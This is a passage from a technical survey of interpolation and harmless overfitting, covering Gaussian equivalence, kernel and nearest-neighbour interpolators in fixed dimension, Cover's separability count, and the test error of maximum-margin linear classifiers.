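The derivation treats the nonlinear remainders as independent noise, although each is a fixed function of the input. Mei and Montanari found that a model with independent Gaussian noise in place of h(g) has the same limiting test error. This is an instance of Gaussian equivalence, in which replacing complicated features with Gaussian ones with the same means and covariances leaves the errors unchanged in the limit.

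The reason is similar to the central limit theorem. A prediction is a sum over many units, each of which contributes little, so on new inputs the prediction and the target are often close to jointly Gaussian. Their means and covariances then determine the test error for any loss function. Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, cautions that "Gaussian equivalence" has several meanings in the literature. Some results concern only the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, while others concern the training and test errors. Kanazawa's theorem concerns the eigenvalues and extends the equivalence to complex-valued features. For these features, the replacement generally needs a second linear term, in the complex conjugate of each unit's input.

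The equivalence can fail when there is enough data to learn more than the linear part of a target. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied random features with n and N proportional to d². They compared two targets with the same Gaussian replacement, one a polynomial in a single direction of the input and the other a polynomial with random coefficients spread over all directions. In simulations with d = 50 and 1,250 examples, the Gaussian prediction was correct for the second target in every case. For the first, it was correct only when the training and test losses were both squared error.

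With the single-direction target, the fitted model contains a multiple of the squared input in that direction. A squared Gaussian variable is skewed, and because this term is large, its skew does not average out against the other terms. The skew changes the share of wrong classifications but not the squared test error, which depends only on means and covariances. Wen and colleagues prove that the replacement gives the correct errors if it keeps the few directions that determine the target and makes only the rest Gaussian.

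More data is not the only way to break the equivalence. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, keep the number of features proportional to n and consider features that are themselves far from Gaussian. Their analysis gives the prediction on a new input x as approximately

x·μ + αz,

where μ is the average fitted coefficient vector, z is an independent standard Gaussian variable and α measures how much the fit varies between training sets. The second part is always Gaussian. The prediction as a whole is Gaussian only if x·μ is, and this can fail when μ lines up with some non-Gaussian structure in the data.

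The Gaussian replacement can give the right test error even when a model's predictions are not Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues fitted linear models with a ridge penalty to 50 examples with 30 features that had two-peaked distributions. With squared loss, the predictions were visibly non-Gaussian, but the replacement still gave the right test error. It gave the wrong error when they mixed some absolute error into the loss, and also for a classifier trained on MNIST digits. Their general formulas rest on an unproved extension of a theorem about Gaussian matrices, but the failures appear directly in the simulations.

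The Gaussian replacement is therefore well justified for the squared-loss regressions with a linear target in the tables above. Heavy-tailed features are another exception. Kanazawa cites 2026 work by Guionnet and Piccolo in which nonlinear models of such data behave differently.

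## Nearest neighbours and kernels in a fixed number of dimensions

Many of the results so far on harmless overfitting let the number of features grow with the number of examples n. In many real problems, the number of input dimensions d is fixed, and more data only packs the training inputs closer together. An exact fit must still pass through every noisy label. Whether the resulting harm disappears as n grows depends on how quickly the fitted function returns to the true function as it moves away from each noisy point.

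### Copying the nearest label

One-nearest-neighbour prediction copies the label of the closest training input, so it interpolates. As n grows, the distance to the nearest neighbour goes to zero, so the prediction at x approaches f(x) plus the noise in one training label. The excess error therefore tends to σ² and the test error to 2σ², which is also the error of any interpolator on new labels at the training inputs.

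In a two-class problem where the label is 1 with probability η(x), the neighbour's label and the new label become, in the limit of a large training set, two independent draws with the same probability. They disagree with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). Cover and Hart used this in 1967 to prove that the limiting test error is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the irreducible error. If each label is flipped with probability 10%, the limiting error is 18%, compared with an optimum of 10%. Any interpolator has the same 18% error on new labels at the training inputs.

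Averaging the k nearest labels cuts the limiting excess error in regression to σ²/k, and this error goes to zero if k grows slowly with n. But for k above 1, the average no longer reproduces the training labels.

### Straight lines between neighbours

An interpolator can do some averaging. With one input dimension, the simplest way is to join neighbouring training points by straight lines. A new input that lies a fraction u of the way from one point to the next gets the prediction (1 − u)y₁ + u·y₂. When the points are close together, f hardly changes between them, and u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The noise therefore adds

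σ²·E[(1 − u)² + u²] = 2σ²/3

to the test error. This is a third less than for one nearest neighbour, but it does not shrink as n grows.

In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) analysed the same method in d dimensions. The method divides the space between the training inputs into simplices (triangles for d = 2, tetrahedra for d = 3) and interpolates linearly between the d + 1 corners of each. Averaged over random points in a simplex, the squared weight on each corner is 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)). Summing over the corners gives a limiting excess error of 2σ²/(d + 2), which is 0.17σ² in ten dimensions.

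The improvement is larger in classification, where a wrong label changes the prediction only if it outweighs the others. If one corner of a simplex has the wrong label, the interpolated value is on the wrong side of one half in only 1/2^d of the volume. With 10% of labels flipped, the limiting test error is still 18% in one dimension, because the rule there copies the nearer label. In ten dimensions it is 10.8%. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra prove that the excess error shrinks exponentially as d increases, provided the noise rate is bounded away from 50% and the class boundary is regular.

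They also point out that certain random forests give the same straight lines in one dimension. Each tree puts its threshold at random between two neighbouring points with different labels, so the average over many trees rises linearly from one label to the other.

### Kernel regression without a penalty

A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities K(x, xᵢ) between the new input x and each training input xᵢ. Without a penalty, the fitted weights reproduce every training label.

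This is minimum-norm linear regression in disguise. One can write the kernel as

K(x, x′) = Σ s_iφ_i(x)φ_i(x′),

where the eigenfunctions φ_i are uncorrelated and have mean square 1 over the input distribution. They act as features, usually infinitely many, and the eigenvalues s_i are their variances. Typical kernels give smooth, slowly varying eigenfunctions large eigenvalues and rapidly oscillating ones small eigenvalues.

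Mallinar and colleagues therefore start from the formula for correlated features. As before, κ solves Σ s_i/(s_i + κ) = n, each term is the share of a coefficient that survives the fit, and D is the sum of the squared shares. The test error, σ² included, is approximately

n/(n − D) · (σ² + lost signal).

If the eigenvalues have a finite sum, κ goes to zero as n grows, and every share tends to 1. If the eigenfunctions can also represent the target, the lost signal vanishes and the test error tends to σ² times the limit of n/(n − D). That limit depends only on how fast the eigenvalues decay.

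### Three rates of decay

Suppose first that the eigenvalues follow a power law, s_i = i^(−α) with α > 1. The shares are L(i) = 1/(1 + κi^α). For large n the sums over i become integrals, so the integral of L is n and the integral of L² is D. Differentiating gives

i·L′(i) = −α·L(i)·(1 − L(i)),

and integrating L by parts then gives

n = ∫L di = −∫i·L′ di = α·∫L(1 − L) di = α(n − D).

So n/(n − D) = α. The test error tends to ασ² and the excess error to (α − 1)σ², so the overfitting is tempered. Mallinar and colleagues get the same result by evaluating both integrals, and they remark that the way complicated terms cancel suggests a simpler derivation.

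The quantity n − D is the sum of L(1 − L), so it counts the eigenfunctions that the fit only partly uses. When α is large, the shares drop abruptly from 1 to 0 around i = n, as if the model had exactly n features, and the noise greatly increases the test error. When α is close to 1, the drop is gradual and the noise spreads over many eigenfunctions.

The other two cases follow the same pattern. For s_i = 1/(i·(log i)^q) with q > 1, D/n goes to zero and the test error tends to σ². Bartlett and colleagues had already found this slow decay to be benign. For s_i = i^(−log i), or anything that decays faster, the shares drop ever more abruptly relative to n, and the test error diverges. Mallinar and colleagues prove these limits for the formula, which is an approximation.

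### Laplace, ReLU tangent and Gaussian kernels

The Laplace kernel of width w is exp(−‖x − x′‖/w), and the Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/w²). The ReLU tangent kernel describes an infinitely wide ReLU network in the lazy regime. For inputs spread over a d-dimensional surface, the i-th eigenvalue of the Laplace kernel decays as a power law in i with exponent (d + 1)/d. The ReLU tangent kernel has the same exponent on a sphere. The Gaussian eigenvalues decay roughly as exp(−i^(2/d)), which is faster than any power law.

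The table gives limiting excess errors in multiples of σ².

| Method | d = 1 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Linear interpolation on simplices | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Laplace or ReLU tangent kernel, by the formula | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian kernel, by the formula | infinite | infinite |

For the Laplace and ReLU tangent kernels, the predicted excess is σ²/d, so overfitting becomes milder as the dimension d increases but never becomes benign. No well-known kernel has eigenvalues that decay slowly enough for benign overfitting in a fixed finite dimension, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open the problem of finding one in closed form.

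Their first synthetic test used 10,000 Gaussian features with exact power-law variances, and label noise of variance σ² = 1. The test error settled near ασ² as n grew, and at n = 1,024 it was close to that value for a range of α. In the second test, they drew inputs uniformly from a sphere and made the training labels pure noise with variance 1. The true function was zero, so the squared predictions on new inputs gave the excess error. Over 100 runs, the median error levelled off for the Laplace kernel and rose with n for the Gaussian kernel. With a small ridge penalty, the Gaussian kernel no longer fitted the training labels exactly, and its error fell towards zero.

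In high dimensions, divergence may appear only at very large sample sizes. On a log-log plot, the slope of the Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues in ten dimensions steepens only as i^0.2, so n must grow 32-fold for the slope near i = n to double. In the sphere experiment, raising the dimension lowered the error at a given n and delayed its rise. With inputs on a sphere in about 1,000 dimensions, Mallinar and colleagues saw no divergence with up to a million examples. The Gaussian kernel, though classed as "catastrophic", therefore need not behave that way at practical sample sizes.

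### The discrepancy in one dimension

In one dimension, it is possible to check the formula for the Laplace kernel by a direct calculation. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra note that the minimum-norm fit there minimises

∫ (f′(x)² + f(x)²/w²) dx

among all functions that pass through the training points. When neighbouring points are much closer together than w, the first term dominates. The best curve between two points is then nearly a straight line, so for a fixed width the Laplace fit approaches piecewise-linear interpolation as n grows.

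The limiting excess error is therefore 2σ²/3, whereas the formula gives σ² (test errors of 1.67σ² and 2σ²). The difference comes from the assumption that independent Gaussian variables can replace the eigenfunctions, not from the algebra, since the formula matched the simulations with artificial Gaussian features. On a line or circle, the real eigenfunctions are waves whose values are all determined by a single number x. In Mallinar and colleagues' sphere experiments, the Laplace kernel's excess error also fell as 1/d, but the results could not distinguish σ²/d from cσ²/d with some c below 1. The direct calculation gives c = 2/3 for d = 1.

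The formula thus puts the Laplace kernel in the right category but gives the wrong constant. Dependence between the eigenfunctions might also change the category. In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) replaced the Gaussian assumption with independent, light-tailed features. They proved that, with high probability, the excess error stays between two positive constants for power-law eigenvalues and grows at least in proportion to n for exponentially decaying ones. Their proof for power laws needs the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix of similarities to be at least of order n·s_n. Independence guarantees this bound, but it can fail for dependent features such as sines and cosines.

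Cheng and colleagues also tested two kernels with power-law eigenvalues. For the one-dimensional Laplace kernel, the smallest eigenvalue fell below that level but the test error stayed bounded, so the condition is not necessary. For a ReLU tangent kernel on a two-dimensional disk, the test error grew with n. They present this as a counterexample to the rule that power-law eigenvalues give tempered overfitting. However, their formula for this kernel is the one for inputs of length 1. At points inside the disk, that formula has no kink at x = x′, unlike the tangent kernel of a real ReLU network, so the test error of such networks may not grow this way.

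### Why smooth exact fits stay wrong

Several proofs that overfitting is not benign use a geometric argument that does not need the Gaussian assumption. Among n training inputs in d dimensions, the distance from a typical input to its nearest neighbour is of order n^(−1/d), and a ball of that radius has volume of order 1/n. If the fitted function is smooth at this scale, an error at a noisy label extends throughout a ball of about that radius. There are about n such balls, so together they cover a share of the input space that does not shrink with more data.

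Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, prove that narrowing the Laplace kernel as n grows does not make interpolation consistent in any fixed odd dimension, even if one chooses the width after seeing the data. When the width is at least comparable to the spacing of the inputs, the geometric argument applies. When the width is much smaller, the fit drops to zero between training points and loses much of the signal.

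For equally spaced inputs on a line, one can calculate the trade-off exactly. Suppose f hardly changes from one input to the next. With a very wide kernel, the noise adds 0.67σ² to the excess error and the fit loses no signal. When the width equals the spacing, the noise adds 0.59σ² and the lost signal adds 0.7% of the mean square of f. When the width is a fifth of the spacing, the noise adds 0.20σ², but the lost signal adds 42%. If the mean square of f is 5σ², the best width gives an excess error of 0.62σ², barely better than straight-line interpolation.

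In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) show that this kind of harm can occur without an exact fit. Their theorem covers any function whose training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction and whose norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolator. The excess error of every such function stays above a positive multiple of σ². These functions include those produced by gradient descent that stops late and by ridge regression with too small a penalty. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues also prove that overfitting with the ReLU tangent kernel is not benign for inputs on part of a sphere with d ≥ 2, whatever the network's depth. This confirms part of what Mallinar and colleagues had derived from the Gaussian approximation, but does not show whether the excess error stays finite.

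Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) prove the most general result of this kind in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*. They measure the smoothness of a function by its Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of its derivatives up to order k, where size means the p-th root of the integral of the p-th power. The earlier kernel results correspond to p = 2, where the minimum-norm fit is linear in the labels. The new theorem allows any p ≥ 1 and most common regression losses, and it applies to every exact fit whose norm is at most g times the minimum.

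The proof has three steps. Placing a separate smooth bump on each training point gives an exact fit, whose norm is an upper limit for the minimum. Next, a fixed fraction of the training points have clearly wrong labels and lie at least a constant times n^(−1/d) from their neighbours. Finally, an inequality between a function's derivatives and its local changes shows that a fit within the norm limit cannot return to the truth quickly around most of these points. With high probability, the excess error is then at least

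C·g^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where C is positive and does not depend on n.

The theorem requires k to lie between d/p and 1.5d/p. With p = 2, this range includes the Laplace kernel's norm, k = (d + 1)/2, only in three or more dimensions, and it excludes the much smoother Gaussian kernel. For the Laplace kernel in three dimensions the exponent is −6, so the guaranteed excess error is 64 times smaller for fits with up to twice the minimum norm than for the minimum-norm fit. The bound approaches zero as g grows, so the theorem does not rule out good performance by much rougher fits.

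### Exact fits that reach the optimum

Some rougher fits do reach the optimum in a fixed dimension. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard smoothing method from 1964, predicts with an average of the training labels weighted by K((x − xᵢ)/h), where h sets the size of the neighbourhood. If K is infinite at zero, the label of a training input outweighs all the others as x approaches that input, so the estimator interpolates. Shepard used such weights to reconstruct surfaces in 1968. Thirty years later, Devroye and colleagues proved that the excess error goes to zero with the weights ‖x − xᵢ‖^(−d).

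Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, showed that an interpolating rule can also converge at the best possible rate. They use the weight function

K(u) = ‖u‖^(−a) for ‖u‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise, with 0 < a < d/2.

About nh^d training inputs, up to a constant, lie within distance h of a new input. When m is large, averaging m labels with the singular weights instead of equal ones multiplies the variance by

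(d − a)²/(d(d − 2a)),

which is 1.125 for d = 1 and a = 1/4. Fitting every noisy label exactly therefore costs 12.5% more variance than a plain average that fits none of them. The condition a < d/2 keeps this factor finite. If a is larger, the nearest few labels can take too much of the weight.

The bias depends on how much f varies within distance h. If f changes by at most a constant times the distance to the power β, for some β between 0 and 1, the squared bias is of order h^(2β) and the variance of order σ²/(nh^d). Choosing h = n^(−1/(2β+d)) balances the two and gives an excess error of order

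n^(−2β/(2β+d)),

the best rate that any method can guarantee for such functions. With additional smoothness assumptions, they extend the result to β up to 2. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra obtain the same rate from singular weights on the k nearest neighbours if k grows suitably with n, as does *Statistical Optimality of Interpolated Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2018).

The singularity alone does not guarantee success. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies weights without a cutoff and finds that overfitting can be benign, tempered or catastrophic depending on a single parameter that controls how local the weights are. With weights ‖x − xᵢ‖^(−b), for instance, the nearest few labels dominate when b is above d, much as in one-nearest-neighbour prediction, while distant labels have most of the weight when b is below d.

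### Smoothness, not dimension, separates the results

The positive and negative results both fix d, allow noise in the labels, assume that f is reasonably smooth, and require an input density bounded above and below by positive constants. However, the impossibility theorems apply to functions whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest norm that an exact fit can have, and the successful rules do not minimise such a norm. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) describes the singular-kernel fit as a smooth local average with small spikes at the training points. As n grows, the spikes become narrow relative to the spacing between inputs, so their share of the volume goes to zero.

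Haas and colleagues conclude that whether overfitting can be benign depends on the size of the fit's derivatives, not on the dimension. They support this with kernels that combine a smooth component and a very narrow one. Mallinar and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a constant δ is added to K(x, x′) only when the two inputs are identical. On the training inputs, this adds δ to the diagonal of the similarity matrix, as a ridge penalty does. The new kernel fits every training label, but at every other input its predictions are those of ridge regression with the original kernel. Haas and colleagues use spikes whose width is positive but shrinks as n grows, and prove that the resulting exact fits converge at the optimal rate in any fixed dimension. They also extend the idea to wide networks by adding tiny, rapid oscillations to the ReLU activation.

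The harmless spikes have to come from the design of the kernel or the weights, because minimising a standard smoothness norm does not produce them. The positive results are therefore not evidence that an ordinary kernel method or a wide ReLU network in the lazy regime will overfit benignly.

A benign method can also need a lot of data to approach its limit. When β = 1, the optimal excess error falls as n^(−2/3) in one dimension but only as n^(−1/6) in ten, so halving it in ten dimensions takes 64 times as much data. At realistic sample sizes, a tempered method with a limiting excess of about 0.1σ² may well predict better than a benign one. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra acknowledge that nearest-neighbour and Nadaraya–Watson methods are rarely the most accurate in practice.

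Belkin, Hsu and Mitra prove that when labels are noisy everywhere, even a benign interpolating classifier is wrong close to every input. The region where it disagrees with the best possible classifier can shrink to zero volume, but with enough data this region comes within any given distance of every point. A random test input almost never falls in the region, so it has almost no effect on the test error. A deliberate search can still find a small change to an input that flips the prediction, and the paper proposes this as a possible explanation for adversarial examples, the barely altered images that neural networks misclassify.

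## Linear classifiers that separate their training data

An exact fit is easier in classification than in regression. A linear classifier predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign of w·x, so it fits a training example whenever w·x has the right sign, regardless of magnitude. Fitting n examples therefore means satisfying n inequalities instead of n equations, which lowers the interpolation threshold and reduces the harm from fitting noise.

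### Counting the separable labellings

Take n points with p features in general position, meaning that any p or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide them into two classes. In 1965 Thomas Cover published the number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

C(n, p) = 2·Σ (n−1 choose i), summed over i = 0, …, p − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first n points. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point in either class, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so C(n, p − 1) labellings extend in two ways, and

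C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1).

The count does not depend on the positions of the points. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace it to the nineteenth-century geometer Schläfli, who used it to count the regions into which hyperplanes divide space.

With p = 5, all 32 labellings of five points are separable, as are 62 of the 64 labellings of six points. For ten points the count is 2·(1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126) = 512, half of the 1,024 labellings. For 20 points it is 10,072 out of 1,048,576, or about 1%.

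The separable share equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most p − 1 heads, which is exactly one half at n = 2p. The drop around this point sharpens as p grows. Between n = 1.8p and n = 2.2p, the share falls from 64% to 38% for p = 5, but from 99.96% to 0.1% for p = 500, so a linear classifier with 500 features can almost always fit 900 random labels. The interpolation threshold for random labels is therefore γ = 1/2, compared with γ = 1 in regression.

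### How signal moves the threshold

Labels that depend on the features are easier to separate. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, derived the threshold for Gaussian features and labels that equal +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β·x)). Let g be the true score β·x divided by its standard deviation, let V = y·g, and let Z be an independent standard Gaussian. For large n and p, the data are separable if γ exceeds

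γ* = min over t of E[max(0, Z − tV)²].

With random labels, V is symmetric around zero, so the expectation is (1 + t²)/2, which has its minimum of 1/2 at t = 0. When the labels follow the score closely, V is mostly positive. A large t then makes Z − tV negative for most examples, and the threshold falls towards zero.

Unequal class sizes also lower the threshold γ* if the classifier has an intercept. When 90% of labels are +1 regardless of the features, γ* is 0.255. In Candès and Sur's simulations with 4,000 examples, no such dataset was separable when γ was below 0.24, and all of them were separable when γ was above 0.28.

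### The maximum-margin classifier

Separable data usually have infinitely many separating directions. The maximum-margin classifier has the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training point, and that distance is the margin. Equivalently, its weight vector w is the shortest that satisfies y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 for every example. The training points closest to the boundary are the support vectors.

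Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards this classifier without being told to. Each update adds a multiple of

Σ y_i x_i / (1 + e^(u_i)), where u_i = y_i w·x_i.

No finite w minimises this loss on separable data, so w grows without limit. As it grows, the factor 1/(1 + e^(u_i)) approaches e^(−u_i), which is by far the largest for the points nearest the boundary. If w has length 10 and two points lie at distances 1 and 2, the nearer one has about 22,000 times the weight of the other. The updates push the boundary away from the nearest points until several are about equally close, and w ends up as a positive combination of these support vectors. This condition characterises the maximum-margin classifier.

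Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction converges in this way, but extremely slowly, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/log t over t steps. Continued training can therefore still improve a classifier long after its training error reaches zero. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the same limit holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of u, but not for heavier tails. For the exponential loss, steadily increasing the step size speeds up convergence to a rate of log(t)/√t.

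### From angle to test error

For uncorrelated Gaussian features of equal variance, the test error depends only on the angle θ between the learned vector w and the true vector β. Suppose first that the labels are clean, so that y is the sign of β·x. The classifier errs when w·x and β·x have opposite signs. Both signs depend only on the projection of x onto the plane through w and β, and that projection is equally likely to point in any direction. The signs differ in two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, out of a full circle of 2π, so the test error is θ/π.

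At a cosine of 0.8, the angle is 36.9° and the error is 20.5%. At a cosine of 0.95, the error is still 10.1%, because the cosine changes slowly when the angle is near zero.

If each label is flipped with probability ν, a classifier with the wrong sign is right on the flipped labels, and the test error becomes

ν + (1 − 2ν)·θ/π.

With 10% of labels flipped and a cosine of 0.8, the test error is 26.4%, of which 10 points are irreducible. The formula also holds for correlated features if one first transforms them to be uncorrelated with unit variance. The cosine is then the correlation between the prediction and the true score.

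### The exact error of the maximum-margin classifier

Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, and Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, independently found the limiting test error for Gaussian features as n and p grow with γ fixed. With uncorrelated features, there are two unknowns, the margin m and the cosine ρ. The margin is the value at which the smallest difference over ρ between the two sides of

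E[max(0, m − ρV − √(1 − ρ²)·Z)²] = (1 − ρ²)γ

is zero, and ρ is the cosine where that happens. The left side is the average squared amount by which a vector with cosine ρ, chosen without regard to the sample, would fall short of the margin m. The right side is the most that fitting the other p − 1 directions can make up. The test error is the probability that ρV + √(1 − ρ²)·Z is negative.

For uncorrelated features, the equations depend only on γ and the distribution of V, which reflects both the strength of the signal and the noise in the labels. For correlated features, Montanari and colleagues' equations also depend on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and the alignment of β with its eigenvectors.

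Deng and colleagues also treat a mixture of two Gaussian classes centred at β and −β, for which V = g + r, where r is the length of β. The test error is then Φ(−ρr), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The equations involve only one-dimensional integrals, and the table gives their solution for r = 1.28, where the best possible classifier has an error of 10%.

| γ | Margin | Cosine | Test error |
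|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 (threshold) | 0 | 0.70 | 18.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 18.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 20.1% |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 21.7% |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 24.0% |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0.45 | 28.3% |
| 10 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 32.4% |

Setting m = 0 in the equations gives a test error of γ* at the threshold, which is 18.5% here and 50% for random labels. Beyond the threshold the classification error rises steadily, whereas the regression error diverges at the threshold and then falls. Montanari and colleagues found the same rise, towards 50%, for logistic labels, and their simulations with 800 features closely matched the formula.

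Extra features make all points easier to separate, including those with noisy labels, so the margin rises even as the error does. A wide margin is therefore not evidence of a good classifier when comparing models of different sizes.

A second descent can appear when the added features carry signal that smaller models lack. Montanari and colleagues computed an example with 400 training examples and 800 equally relevant features. Beyond the threshold, the error fell until the model included all 800 features (γ = 2), then rose. When Deng and colleagues gave every feature equal weight, the lowest error lay beyond the threshold at every signal strength they plotted. For classifiers on random nonlinear features, Montanari and colleagues conjecture that replacing the features with Gaussian ones gives the correct error. The error calculated this way falls steadily as width increases.

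### Why classification tolerates fitted noise

For Gaussian inputs, one can write any linear prediction as

S·f(x) + C·z,

where f(x) is the true score with variance r², and z is an independent standard Gaussian. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, call S the survival of the signal and C the contamination. The two kinds of excess error are

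regression: (1 − S)²r² + C²

classification, with clean labels and S > 0: (1/π)·arctan(C/(S·r)).

Regression needs S close to 1 and C close to 0, whereas classification needs only a small ratio of C to S·r, because multiplying a prediction by a positive constant does not change its sign.

Suppose the three features in the farm example are Gaussian, and the agronomist only wants to predict whether the yield relation puts a farm above or below average. The exact fit with a nitrogen coefficient of 10 has an excess squared error of 81.5, nearly 14 times the null predictor's, yet it predicts the wrong sign on only 29% of farms. The minimum-norm fit predicts the wrong sign on 16%. However, the exact fit with a nitrogen coefficient of −10 predicts the wrong sign on 56%.

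Noise can make a predictor poor at regression but still usable as a classifier. With uncorrelated features, γ = 1.1 and an SNR of 5, the minimum-norm interpolator has twice the null predictor's excess squared error, but it predicts the wrong sign for only about 32% of new inputs.

With correlated features, the contrast can be much larger. The next table again uses minimum-norm regression with 1,000 examples, σ² = 1 and r² = 5, where ten directions of variance 1 carry the signal. The same fitted model is used for both tasks, and the last column compares the sign of its prediction with the sign of the true score. The null predictor has a squared error of 5, and guessing gets the sign wrong 50% of the time.

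| Weak directions | Survival S | Excess squared error | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 of variance 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 10,000,000 of variance 0.001 | 0.09 | 4.13 | 5% |
| 100,000 of variance 0.1 | 0.09 | 4.18 | 27% |
| 100,000 of variance 1 | 0.01 | 4.96 | 47% |

The two middle rows have the same total weak variance, so they have nearly the same shrinkage and squared error. But the ten million directions spread the noise and the lost signal much more thinly. The contamination is small even compared with the signal, which has shrunk by 91%, so the predicted sign is right for 95% of inputs.

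Muthukumar and colleagues prove a general version for two levels of variance, with far fewer strong directions than examples and far more weak ones. If the strong directions have variance 1, the regression error vanishes when the sum of the weak variances grows more slowly than n, while the classification error vanishes under the milder condition that the sum of their squares does. Between these two conditions, the regression error tends to that of the null predictor and the classification error tends to zero. Flipping a fixed share ν of the training labels, with ν below one half, does not change the limits, because it only multiplies the surviving signal by 1 − 2ν. At a finite sample size, the flips increase the angle. The proof requires Gaussian features, or at least independent ones with light tails, and does not cover kernels.

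Their classification result concerns the minimum-norm fit to labels of ±1, but with enough features this fit is the maximum-margin classifier. Every training point then becomes a support vector, so all the inequalities y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 hold with equality. For uncorrelated Gaussian features, Muthukumar and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − 2/n if

p > 10n·ln n + n − 1,

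or about 4,700 features for 100 examples. In their experiments it happened with far fewer features than their bounds require. In this regime, gradient descent on the squared and logistic losses leads to the same classifier.

At more moderate ratios the training loss can matter. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, compared losses, using the best ridge penalty for each. Squared loss did poorly, while the logistic and hinge losses gave errors extremely close to the lowest any method could achieve.

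### How many separating classifiers predict well

The maximum-margin classifier is only one of the vectors that separate the data. For inputs distributed symmetrically around the origin, Cover and Efron's results imply that the vectors that separate a separable dataset make up on average 1/C(n, p) of all directions, or 1/512 for ten points with five features. If most of these vectors predicted well, the choice of training algorithm would hardly matter.

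Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, concluded that the vast majority of interpolating classifiers have a small test error compared with the worst one. They also conjectured that as models grow, the test errors concentrate around a single value.

In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) study linear classifiers drawn uniformly at random from all those of unit length that separate the training data. They consider logistic labels and a mixture of two Gaussian classes. For a fixed signal strength and large enough γ, they prove that all but an exponentially small share of these separators have nearly the same cosine with the true direction, and so nearly the same test error. This typical error is higher than that of standard algorithms.

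In the mixture with r = 1 and ten features per example, the best possible classifier, which knows β, has an error of 16%. Chen and El Alaoui's equations give a typical separator a cosine of about 0.07 and an error of 47%, barely better than guessing. The maximum-margin classifier has a cosine of 0.29 and an error of 39%, close to the 38% of the best estimate from the data. By their formula, the fraction of separators that do at least as well as the maximum-margin one is roughly e^(−0.027p), which is less than one in a hundred billion for p = 1,000 features.

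Most of a random separator's length lies in directions perpendicular to all the training inputs. Its components in these directions cannot cause a training mistake, but they add noise to every new prediction, just as a random starting vector does in regression. For large γ, a random separator's cosine is typically about 0.8r/γ, while the maximum-margin separator's is about r/√γ.

Chen and El Alaoui also ran simulations with 3,000 features, r = 1, and between 0.01 and 1 examples per feature. A convex optimisation method and gradient descent on the logistic loss both clearly beat the typical separator at every ratio. Good separators are therefore very rare in this setting, and gradient descent finds them because of its bias towards particular solutions.

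Signal strength explains the disagreement with the 2020 paper. Chen and El Alaoui found that that paper's analysis of the Gaussian mixture relies on an assumption that can hold only if the distance between the class centres grows with the dimension. With a signal that strong, the typical separator predicts well. More data has a similar effect, because it shrinks the set of separators until all that remain are close to the true direction.

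## Neural networks trained until they fit noisy labels

The exact formulas for test error so far apply to models that are linear in their fitted weights. A neural network with all its layers trained is not, so much of the evidence on how fitting noise affects it comes from experiments with deliberately corrupted labels. Zhang and colleagues had already found that test error rises with the share of random labels, but their experiment did not settle whether more data would undo that rise.

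### Noise profiles

Mallinar and colleagues use the noise profile, which plots test error against the share p of corrupted training labels in the limit of infinitely many training examples. They estimate this limit by drawing the curve for several training set sizes n and looking at where the curves settle.

With two classes, the ends of the curve of test error against label noise p are nearly fixed. At p = 0 the curve starts at the error on uncorrupted data, and at p = 50% it must reach 50%, because the labels then contain no information. The shape in between shows the kind of overfitting. If overfitting is benign, the curve stays at the optimum until just before p = 50% and then jumps. If it is tempered, the curve climbs gradually, and if it is catastrophic, the curve jumps to 50% as soon as there is any noise.

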